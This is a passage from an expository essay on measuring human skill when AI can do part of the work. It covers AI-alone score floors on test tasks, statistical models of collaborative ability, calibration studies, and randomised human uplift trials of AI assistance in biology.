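| 0.50 | 33% | 3 times |
| 0.70 | 18% | 5.7 times |

At a floor of 0.7, the company learns roughly as much from its twenty tasks as it would from three or four tasks that the assistant could never pass alone.

A task loses more information about weaker candidates. With a floor of 0.5, it keeps 47 per cent of its information about someone who can do the human part nine times in ten, but only 9 per cent about someone who can do it one time in ten. Tasks with high floors are therefore worst at separating people with no skill from people with a little, which matters to an employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring people with no skill.

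### How many runs are enough?

Testers usually estimate a question's guessing rate from candidates' answers, but they can estimate a task's AI floor before any candidate attempts it, by having the AI do the task many times and counting the passes.

If every attempt fails, a tester needs 29 attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the true floor is below 0.10, and 59 to be as confident that it is below 0.05. If the floor were 0.10, *n* independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.052 for 28 attempts and 0.047 for 29. At the same confidence level, five failed attempts show only that the floor is below 0.45, and ten that it is below 0.26.

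Peh and colleagues require a higher confidence level when a tester tries several strategies, because each one is another chance to be misled by luck. With four strategies and a limit of 0.10, the tester needs 42 clean runs of each. They also require that a careful user can get full marks, because a task that nobody can do could also have a low floor.

Small samples are especially risky when designers revise a task until it passes the check. A task with a floor of 0.3 has a 17 per cent chance of producing no passes in five runs. If the designer rewrites it four times without really lowering the floor, and checks each version with five runs, there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one of the five versions will produce no passes. A fresh set of runs on the final version would avoid this problem.

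### Which strategy to run

An AI may fail a task when prompted one way and do it easily when prompted another. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, then the strongest public model, 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss university. It got 55.9 per cent right when given only the question, 65.1 per cent when told to reason first, and 65.8 per cent when they took a majority vote over eight ways of asking. None of these methods requires knowledge of the subject, so a tester who tried only the plain question would have set the floor about ten points too low.

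At least one of the eight ways produced a correct answer for 85.1 per cent of the questions. Students aren't guaranteed that score, because they need some knowledge to recognise which answer is right. Peh and colleagues similarly don't count a strategy as low-effort if it involves reading the materials closely and catching the AI's mistakes, because that is the skill they want to measure.

Changing a setting can be enough for an AI to solve a task it previously failed. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a hiring test at the AI developer Anthropic that allows applicants to use AI. Hume tried a new problem on the company's own model, Claude Opus 4.5, which failed to find the most efficient solution until Hume gave it a longer thinking budget. An applicant could have made the same change without understanding the problem.

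Strategies can also become easier to carry out. Shrivastava (2026), in *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World*, proposes giving students extra credit only for work that beats a declared AI baseline. Shrivastava argues that if students can have an AI write a program, test it, read the results and try again, the instructor should run the same loop when setting the baseline. This loop might once have been laborious for a student who had to copy each error message back by hand. Coding agents now run it unprompted, so the baseline can rise even if the underlying model is no better.

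### New models and new wording

Hume's test shows how quickly the score that AI can reach alone can rise. The original version gave applicants four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and about 1,000 people took it over a year and a half. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by leaving the whole task to Claude. The next model, Claude Opus 4, beat almost all of them. Hume then made a second version, which started from the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle and had a two-hour limit. It lasted several months before Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within that limit.

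Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a new edition of the test. The tester has to rerun the low-effort strategies, drop tasks whose floors have risen too far, and use some shared tasks to put old and new scores on the same scale. Until then, everyone must use the same fixed version of the model, or two applicants with equal skill may face different floors.

Changes that make no difference to people can also move the floor. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points. This matters because test developers often produce several versions of a question by altering names or other surface details, and expect them to be equally hard. In one of Peh and colleagues' tasks, the AI tended to leave a fault that a careful person would remove. The researchers added six facts to close gaps in the materials,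 which didn't alter the human part of the task. When they then pasted in the whole task, the fault appeared in 4 of 10 attempts instead of 9, so a copier's chance of avoiding it rose from 10 to 60 per cent. When they pasted the same task in pieces, the fault still appeared every time.

Each version of a question therefore needs its own runs. Testing four strategies 42 times each on each of ten versions takes 1,680 runs for what a candidate would see as a single question.

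Universities have started to test exam questions on AI, but not with this rigour. *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (Islam and Roelleke, 2026) describes a database course of about 270 students who could use AI in part of the exam. The teaching team put draft questions to tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and rewrote those that the tools answered too easily. For example, they changed "list and explain the data warehouse schemas" to "list and classify the main data warehouse schemas". The paper doesn't report how often they ran each question or how often the AI passed, and asking for classification probably doesn't make the question much harder for a current model. Students could also choose their own tools, so no single AI-only score could serve as the floor for the whole class.

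### What the simulations found

Between 24 and 30 October 2026, Peh and colleagues saved about 700 runs of cheap strategies on draft tasks for a commercial test of AI skills. Most were full pastes or pastes in pieces. The AI, a current commercial model, coped with most of the usual ways of making a task hard:

| What the designers added | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| Facts in a side panel or behind a button | Used them once the candidate pasted them in, with full marks in 5 of 5 runs on three tasks |
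| A calculation in several steps | Got it right in 5 of 5 runs |
| Two figures that contradict each other | Pointed out the conflict in 10 of 10 runs |
| Errors in a draft, with the source document supplied | Corrected them all, in 10 of 10 runs and 5 of 5 |
| Pressure or disagreement in the materials | Took the careful course in every run on two tasks |

They also tried to test how well people instruct an AI agent that works unsupervised. The agent handled customer messages overnight, including demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. It issued no refunds and made no wrong cancellations, even when its instructions were a single line. Candidates who wrote poor instructions would therefore do as well as those who wrote careful ones.

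Some task materials gave away what the candidate was supposed to work out. One task included two sentences that pointed to what the candidate should notice. With those sentences, the AI mostly handed a decision back to the person responsible for it, but without them it recommended a course of action itself in 7 or 8 of 10 runs. So a designer who adds a hint to be fair to candidates may also raise the score the AI can get alone.

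Of 16 tasks intended for the test, ten met the designers' standard because plain copying produced work that didn't pass. Five others relied entirely on questions that candidates answer about their work with the AI switched off, and the designers had to remove the AI from the last one. When they tried stronger low-effort strategies on the ten, only three tasks resisted them in every condition. Two of those three had qualified based on an argument about how the task works, without any runs, so only one had been tested and passed. Three more resisted the strategies only when candidates paste once and don't relay later messages. This is good evidence that checking with plain copying alone is too weak, though the exact numbers come from a small set of tasks.

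In November, the designers graded 155 runs of plain copying on 12 tasks. One reached the passing standard, on a task that they have since revised. If all 155 runs had come from a single task, they would show that plain copying passes that task no more than about 3 per cent of the time. But there were only about 13 runs per task, and 13 runs without a pass show only that the pass rate for that task is below 21 per cent. Another 85 of the copied answers reached the lower, basic standard, which Peh and colleagues describe as correct and safe, so in more than half of the runs an employer would have received usable work from someone who contributed nothing.

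There are several reasons to expect higher floors in practice. The designers revised their tasks against the same model until the tasks passed, and most conditions had only five or ten runs. Their own AI assistant read and marked the October replies, and they warn that language models tend to favour their own text. They also work for the institute developing the test as a product, although they publish the results that count against it. The routine check for new tasks is still five runs, which they acknowledge is too few to establish a low floor.

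### Simulated candidates and real ones

Copying is easy to simulate, because the AI's reply to a pasted task is what a copier would send. Other kinds of candidate are harder to simulate. When Peh and colleagues told an AI to play careless applicants who share too much or check too much, it mostly behaved carefully anyway. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem when models played ten-year-olds in a reading test. Real pupils got 69 per cent right on average, while the models scored close to 100, and more capable models gave worse imitations. Simulation can therefore estimate the floor set by copying, but it can't yet replace trials with real people who have some skill.

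People also don't divide neatly into those who can do the task and those who copy. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs about their own political views and were asked to edit them until they were accurate. They made changes only 23 per cent of the time, and most of those were minor. But in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), some people pasted the whole task while others used AI to check or extend an answer they had already written.

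An analyst who wrongly assumes that everyone falls back on AI in the same way might misjudge the floor by a lot but people's abilities by only a little. Nobody has tested this with AI, but research on guessing found a similar pattern. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* compared a model that gives each question one guessing rate with a model that lets the rate differ between people. In simulations, the first model underestimated guessing rates by about 0.38 on average. Its ability estimates were only slightly worse than the second model's. With 100 people and six questions, their typical error was 0.93 instead of 0.90.

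Some people using an AI score lower than the AI does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical cases and asked what might be wrong. Three AI models from 2024, given the full descriptions, named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important details. People also often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer.

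Most of them would have got a better answer by pasting in the whole description. On a test like this, some of the difference between high and low scorers could come from knowing that trick, and that part of the difference would disappear once candidates learned it. When a job or qualification is at stake, the tester should assume that they will learn it, which is a good reason to use the floor even if today's candidates fall below it.

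The formula also implies that nobody does worse than *c*, so it leaves out people who spoil the AI's correct work, as Dr Novak did when she wrongly overruled it on 70 scans. Tasks the AI can do alone therefore reveal something the formula misses, which is whether a person leaves a right answer unchanged. In their checking tasks, Peh and colleagues put true but surprising statements next to the errors, and candidates must correct the errors and leave the true statements as they are. If the test rewarded only corrections, a candidate who distrusted everything would do well.

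### What stays testable as models improve

A task can be safe from copying because of its structure. Suppose a supplier sends a new price list after the applicant has pasted the contract into the AI. However capable the AI is, its reply can't take the new prices into account unless the applicant passes them on. Likewise, if stopping an automated process requires pressing a button, a written reply can't stop it. Peh and colleagues prove that in such cases the pass rate is zero for strategies that don't relay the information or take the action.

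That protection depends on limiting the AI to a chat window. An agent that can read incoming messages and operate the software could read the price list and press the button itself. Assessors can forbid such an agent, but if the employer uses one, the test then measures a skill the job no longer requires.

Open-ended tasks may also show what a person can add, because the AI's best result may not be the best possible. Shrivastava's planned assignment asks students to improve a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Programs get scores for several qualities, such as speed and compactness, and a student earns extra credit for a combination that no AI program in the baseline can match. Suppose one AI program scores 4 for speed and 1 for compactness, and another scores 1 and 4. If each is drawn on a graph as a rectangle from the origin, with its scores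 as the side lengths, the two together cover an area of 7. A student's program that scores 3 on both adds 4 to that area, and the added area determines the extra credit.

The added area shows that the program is better than the baseline, but not that the student made it better, since a stronger AI or a lucky run could also have produced the gain. Shrivastava therefore sets a margin that a program must exceed and suggests adding evidence such as design reports and oral checks. Hume considered requiring applicants to beat Claude by a wide margin but decided against it. People typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, while Claude worked so fast that their best strategy might be to watch it work.

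Hume instead chose puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions, far from anything Claude was likely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first one, and applicants' early scores matched the quality of their past work well. But the puzzles no longer resemble the job, which now consists largely of difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they work. Hume finds these skills hard to test objectively in a short time. If testers keep only the tasks that AI fails, their tests may become more like puzzles and leave out much of the job. Messick called this threat construct under-representation.

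Testers may also be unable to find a suitable task for some skills. If none of Shrivastava's students beats the baseline, the scoring may be too narrow, the students may have needed more support, or the AI may already supply everything the skill would add. Shrivastava would then ask whether the skill should still decide the grade in an advanced course, but wouldn't conclude that it is useless. A student may need to understand Bloom filters to design something larger, even if the AI always writes the better filter.

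## Is working well with AI a separate ability?

Two people who do equally well alone may get different results with the same assistant. If that difference persists across tests, an employer could look for people who are good at working with AI. If it is mostly luck, or if the people who do best alone also always do best with AI, a separate test would add little. Riedl and Weidmann have made the most direct attempt to find out. The November 2026 version of their statistical model estimates each person's collaborative ability, meaning the ability to solve problems with an AI, separately from the ability to solve them alone.

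### A model with two abilities

The model extends the logistic curve from item response theory. For person *i* and question *j*, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} \text{logistic}(\theta_i - \beta_j) & \text{working alone} \\ \text{logistic}(\kappa_i - (\beta_j + \gamma_j)) & \text{working with the AI} \end{cases}$$

where logistic(*x*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The symbols are:

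- θ (theta) is the person's ability when working alone.
- κ (kappa) is the person's ability when working with the AI, including whatever the AI adds on average.
- β (beta) is the question's difficulty for people working alone.
- γ (gamma) is the change in that difficulty when people have the AI. It is negative for questions on which the AI helps more than usual, and positive where it helps less.

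Suppose Maria has a θ of 0.5 and a κ of 1.8. On a question with a β of 1, she has a 38 per cent chance of answering correctly alone. If the AI is good at that question, with a γ of −0.4, her chance rises to 77 per cent with its help. On an equally hard question where the AI tends to mislead people, with a γ of 1, it rises only to 45 per cent. Riedl and Weidmann call the difference between κ and θ, here 1.3, the person's boost.

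Including γ in effect compares Maria with other people who answered the same questions with an AI. Without it, anyone who happened to get questions that suit the AI would look like a good collaborator.

Her κ still mixes her own contribution with the AI's. To compare AI models, Riedl and Weidmann split it into two parts:

$$\kappa_i = \kappa_i^{\text{human}} + \kappa_m^{\text{AI}}$$

The last term is the same for everyone who uses AI model *m*, so any remaining differences between those people belong to κ-human.

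### What people and the AI scored

The data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used test of AI models. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Chang and colleagues assigned the questions and the AI at random and paid ten cents for each correct answer. They also prevented people from copying and pasting the question text, so people had to type their questions to the AI themselves.

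Riedl and Weidmann analysed the answers of 667 people. They report that people working alone got 55.5 per cent right, while GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent and Llama alone got 39. They estimate that access to GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and access to Llama by 16. (Their 2025 version put the gains at 29 and 23 points.) The Llama result looks remarkable because Llama did much worse than people on its own but still helped them considerably.

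It looks less remarkable in light of how Chang and colleagues tested the AI. The scores of 71 and 39 match a condition in which the AI had to reply with a single letter, which left it no room to work through a problem. Chang and colleagues also gave it the full question and let it answer freely, as it would in a chat. Weighting their results by the number of questions in each subject gives these percentages:

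| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, single letter | 71 | 39 |
| AI alone, free answer | 87 | 64 |
| Person and AI | 78 | 69 to 73 |

The ranges reflect whether people had to answer the question themselves before asking the AI. People with GPT-4o scored higher than the model did when it answered with a single letter, but about nine points lower than it did when it could write out an answer. So there was no complementarity with GPT-4o on average, although people gained a lot from using it. People with Llama did better than either people or Llama alone, but not in every subject. On the moral questions, those assigned to Llama scored 79 per cent alone and 72 to 74 per cent with it.

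### How closely the two abilities are related

Riedl and Weidmann compared their two-ability model with a simpler one that gives each person a single ability. The two-ability model predicted answers it had not been fitted to better, by about five standard errors. That could happen even if AI only shrank the differences between people without changing their order. The correlation between θ and κ is more informative because it would be 1 in that case.

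The estimated correlation between people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI is 0.34. The 95 per cent credible interval is 0.15 to 0.54, which means the true value has a 95 per cent probability of being in that range if the model is right. Squaring 0.34 gives 0.12, so ability when working alone would predict only 12 per cent of the variation in ability with AI. But three solo questions per person are a weak basis for this estimate. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), which raises the share to 41 per cent.

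The higher figure may partly reflect how those people worked. In ChatBench, the only people who did a second round of solo work were those who had to answer each question themselves before asking the AI. Committing to an answer first may have led them to rely more on their own knowledge afterwards.

But a correlation of 1 may be too strict a standard for calling two abilities the same. Riedl and Weidmann estimated solo ability separately in the two solo rounds, and those estimates correlated at 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98) after the model allowed for measurement error. Both rounds involved the same kind of work, so 0.64 is not very far below what a single ability would produce, and the two intervals overlap. The two-ability model still predicted better in this group, which is evidence for some separate skill, though that skill is probably much more closely tied to solo ability than one would infer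 from the 0.34 figure.

### Why the gap between people narrows

The variance of ability fell from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they had AI, which Riedl and Weidmann report as a narrowing of 59 per cent. Variance uses squared distances from the average, so the change looks larger than it does in the standard deviation, which fell by about 35 per cent.

They also used their model to simulate how each person's answers would change with AI, and divided people into thirds by solo ability. In the simulation with GPT-4o, people in every third corrected about 70 per cent of their wrong answers and changed about 15 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. So weaker people gained more because they had more wrong answers to correct, not because they were better at using AI.

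The simulated figures imply that the gap between the top and bottom thirds shrank from about 25 percentage points to 5. The gap shrank more than the overall spread did because people's ranking also changed. Some people who were strong alone were only average with AI, and some who were weak alone did very well with it.

Riedl and Weidmann accept that a ceiling effect accounts for part of the narrowing, because the best solvers have little room to improve on multiple-choice questions. AI might widen good solvers' lead on an open-ended task such as designing a product, but ChatBench can't show whether it would.

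A smaller gap also fits plain copying, since a tool that answers everything makes everyone's score the same.

### Were people just copying?

Riedl and Weidmann found that AI assistance helped people even on questions the AI got right in no more than half of its attempts, which they labelled unsolvable. This suggests that people do more than copy the AI, since copying wouldn't help on questions it can't answer. People gained 0.80 log-odds on unsolvable questions and 1.40 on solvable ones. For someone with an even chance of success alone, these gains would raise the chance to 69 and 80 per cent respectively. People who gained more on solvable questions also tended to gain more on unsolvable ones, with a correlation of 0.80.

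In another test, Riedl and Weidmann checked whether people could tell who was right when they disagreed with the AI. The participants had answered each question before seeing the AI's answer. Someone who switched to the AI's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would adopt 60 per cent of the AI's correct answers and keep 40 per cent of their own correct answers. These figures add up to 100, as they would for any fixed rate of switching. Across 1,395 disagreements, the total was 147, which suggests that people had some idea of who was right.

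Both tests depend on the single-letter scores, which is a serious weakness. GPT-4o got 49 per cent of the high-school mathematics questions right when it had to answer with a single letter, but 85 per cent when it could write freely. It could therefore answer many of the "unsolvable" questions in an ordinary chat, and people could improve their scores on them by copying its answers. Some people who seemed to keep a correct answer against the AI's advice may also have been chatting with an AI that agreed with them. In a pilot, Chang and colleagues looked at 66 cases in which someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and in 63 of them the AI had given the new answer.

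Riedl and Weidmann's analysis of the free-answer scores provides better evidence. In cases where the person and the AI each had less than an even chance of success alone, together they did 4.6 percentage points better (0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always following whichever of the two was more likely to be right. Copying the AI's usual answer would not produce that gain. But the gain is small and is based on predicted chances rather than a direct count, and the model used to estimate it predicted answers only slightly better than a simpler one.

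The conversations in ChatBench suggest how such gains might arise. Chang and colleagues examined successful conversations about questions that the AI alone got right less than a tenth of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the AI gave the correct answer during the chat. The person's wording may have helped the AI, but some of these correct answers must have been luck, because the researchers looked only at successful conversations.

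### Advice without a conversation

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people an AI's answer but no way to question it. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admissions test. Some people also saw an explanation, which made them more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed this experiment by separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

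| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, % right | 87.7 | 81.5 | 58.2 |
| AI alone, % right | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| People with AI advice, % right | 91.2 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| Change from people alone when the AI was right, points | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change from people alone when the AI was wrong, points | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. They did better overall because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, those judging book reviews would do worse than people working alone once its accuracy fell below about 63 per cent.

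People also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, they varied almost as much in deference as in judgement. A ranking of people by their assisted scores could therefore change if the AI started making more mistakes, even if everyone behaved as before.

Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with ChatBench, where people gained even on "unsolvable" questions, and conclude that conversation adds something that one-way advice does not. This is plausible, since a person in a chat can ask the AI for its working or supply a missing fact. But the comparison is uneven, because Bansal and colleagues' AI showed a wrong answer on all 23 of those questions, whereas the AI in ChatBench may often have answered an "unsolvable" question correctly. A fairer comparison would sort the ChatBench conversations by what the AI replied.

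### Understanding what the AI needs to know

Riedl and Weidmann suspected that people who collaborate well with AI can work out what information the AI has and what they have to tell it. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the general capacity to reason about what others know and want. A language model rated people's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this perspective-taking, such as explaining how much the writer already knew or asking whether the AI could be wrong.

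Riedl and Weidmann found that people rated higher on perspective-taking benefited more from working with AI, but they found no reliable link between these ratings and people's scores when working alone. The AI also gave better replies on questions where a person showed more perspective-taking than usual for them, which makes the result harder to explain by a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots.

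None of this shows that perspective-taking causes better results. Nobody assigned people to take the AI's perspective, and the ratings come from the same messages the AI was answering. A clear, complete message can get a good reply whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. The rating instructions add to the problem because one of their signs of poor perspective-taking is asking the AI to "answer this question" without saying what the question is, which will get anyone a useless reply.

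The statistical evidence is also thin. The estimated extra benefit with AI was 0.65 log-odds per rating point, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26. The interval includes zero under some other reasonable starting assumptions. Riedl and Weidmann say they can't isolate a causal effect. An experiment could isolate one by teaching a random half of the participants to consider what the AI lacks.

Part of collaborative ability may simply be skill at giving the AI the information it needs. Chang and colleagues studied more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations. In 69 per cent, the person's first request did not closely copy the question, and people often left out information the AI needed.

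Someone who retyped every question into GPT-4o and copied the reply could expect to score about 87 per cent, compared with the average of 78. That person's estimated collaborative ability would then be high. Peh and colleagues object that nobody screened tasks like these for what the AI can do alone. In an ordinary chat window, anyone could get the same advantage by pasting in the questions.

### Knowing when to trust yourself

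Part of the skill may be judging how likely one's own answers are to be right. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Some saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They measured each person's calibration as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so someone who is 75 per cent sure on average and right 75 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated.

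The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, but 68 per cent of people with AI did worse than they would have by always following it. People who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among equally accurate people, an improvement of one standard deviation in calibration went with an extra gain of 1.4 points. Overconfident people lost out more when the AI was right, and underconfident people lost out more when it was wrong.

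In Caplin and colleagues' study, the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles shrank by 34 per cent, about as much as the standard deviation did in Riedl and Weidmann's study. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have shrunk by 61 per cent if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. They had 80 answers without AI from each person who used it, so they measured solo ability much better than ChatBench did. Their study is not fully independent of Riedl and Weidmann's, because Weidmann worked on both.

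If calibration matters this much, a tester could measure part of what looks like collaborative ability by asking people, without any AI involved, how sure they are of their own answers. That may not work for every kind of AI help, because someone who judges their own work well may still judge work done with AI badly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports two studies in which people used a language model on LSAT-style problems. They scored higher but still overrated their results by about four points, and the usual tendency for the weakest performers to overrate themselves most shrank or disappeared.

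Evidence from professionals is mixed. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the calibration analysis to 227 radiologists. Better-calibrated radiologists again gained more than others of similar accuracy, but the average gain from AI was only half a percentage point. The calibration result was not statistically significant in several subgroups or with other measures of calibration. Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, also reports that Yu and colleagues found that performance without AI did not consistently predict who benefited among 140 radiologists in the same dataset.

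*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. These differences in real work are large, but they don't show who was more skilled, because a radiologist who often rejects the AI's findings may be right to do so. Rejections also fell with experience, from 30 per cent of flagged clots at first to 12 per cent by the second year, so a test taken in the first month might not describe someone's later work.

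The way people use an AI may also be linked to how well they later do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with AI and then similar puzzles alone. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone afterwards (correlation 0.36), while those who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse (correlation −0.22). The researchers didn't assign people to either habit, so the correlations don't show that the habits affected how well people played alone. They had also given the assistant the best next move, so anyone could play well by asking for it. With an assistant like that, a high assisted score may partly reflect a willingness to ask for answers.

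### Ranking one person against another

Riedl and Weidmann don't rank individuals, and three solo questions each would be too few to do so. If one person can solve 70 per cent of such questions and another 50 per cent, the weaker person will tie with or beat the stronger one on three questions 46 per cent of the time. In one of their analyses, the typical uncertainty in the estimate of a person's solo ability was 0.91, which is larger than the standard deviation across people of 0.85.

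That standard deviation also conflicts with the variance used to calculate the 59 per cent narrowing, 1.39, which implies a standard deviation of 1.18. The two figures apparently come from different versions of the model, so the exact size of the narrowing is uncertain, although the narrowing itself is well supported.

Both AI models date from 2024, and current ones would get nearly all of these questions right. Riedl and Weidmann expect stronger AI to make collaborative ability more valuable, because in their data it helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. That may hold for varied, open-ended work. On questions like ChatBench's, better AI would leave people fewer mistakes to catch, and the remaining differences between people might come mainly from whether they give the AI the whole question and accept its answer. Each person in ChatBench used only one AI, so we can't tell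 from the data whether someone who works well with GPT-4o would do equally well with Llama.

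## What do human uplift studies measure?

A developer about to release an AI model runs a human uplift study to measure how much more people could do with the model, including harmful things, than with an alternative such as internet search. The company with the invoices, by contrast, wants to know what Ruth and Daniel can do. In the strongest uplift studies, participants are randomly assigned to the model or the alternative, so any other difference between the groups is due to chance.

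### The average effect of an offer

Let $Y_i(1)$ be person *i*'s result if researchers offer the AI, and $Y_i(0)$ the same person's result if they offer only the alternative. Nobody can do the same test afresh under both conditions, but a randomised trial of *N* people can estimate the average difference:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\bigr)$$

A human uplift study's estimate applies to a particular AI, population, set of tasks, time limit and comparison condition, and could change if any of them did. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, calls the result a "point-in-time effect".

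The measured uplift is also the effect of offering the AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose using the AI raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points, but only 60 per cent of those offered it use it. The average effect of the offer is then 12 points. If 10 per cent of the control group secretly use an AI, the difference between the groups shrinks to 10 points.

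*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the AI. As a secondary check, researchers can divide the 10 points by the difference in use between the groups, 0.6 − 0.1, to recover the 20 points. This works if the offer affects results only by getting people to use the AI, and if everyone who would use it secretly would also use it when offered. A developer may care more about the effect of the offer, since releasing a model makes it available but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it well.

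Uplift is the difference between how people perform with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how competent they are. It is zero for professionals who would all succeed without AI and for beginners who would all fail even with it. It also doesn't measure what the AI can do, because people may not ask for its best advice, believe it or be able to carry it out. Luca Righetti, who helped run the first trial described below, writes in a post for METR, a research group that tests AI models, that such a trial measures what a model can do at its best combined with participants' ability to use it. The trial doesn't separate the two, but it also avoids dividing the credit between them, which would depend on whether one counts the person or the AI first.

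### Three trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of the three trials, which took place in a laboratory. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The main outcome was success in three core tasks that together model the work of building a virus. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

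Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), and so did five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the ratio is very uncertain. The trial gives better evidence about the difference in percentage points, which a standard method puts between roughly 10 points lower with AI and 7 points higher. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, a gain of 15 points. The trial counts against a gain that large, but it can't exclude a doubling of a low success rate.

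Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI, % succeeding | Internet only, % succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82 | 78 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
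| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Because so few people had finished, the researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is likely but not certain.

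The main outcome also depended heavily on a few capable people. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at DNA assembly, about 3 per cent of the AI group and 2 per cent of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual rates were about 5 and 7 per cent, so the people who succeeded at one tended to succeed at the other.

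A study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet and over 17 per cent for novices with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

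The AI often scored higher alone than novices did using it. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25 per cent, experts using the internet 33 per cent and the best model alone 49 per cent. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it, which was higher than the experts' 31 per cent but only equal to the average model alone. Novices who deferred more to the AI also tended to score higher. AI did improve novices' scores, but much of this uplift may come from people passing on the AI's answers.

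The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think that conversation with an AI may be especially valuable on open-ended tasks. But the participants could also search the internet, and a few of them found some of the questions posted there in full, whereas the models answered from a single prompt. Part of the seven-point advantage may therefore have come from the extra resources.

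This study was also less thoroughly randomised than the laboratory trial. Ten of the 57 people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. The other 47 did the long virology and coding tasks and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. A result based on thousands of answers from ten people may be precise for those ten but uncertain for novices in general.

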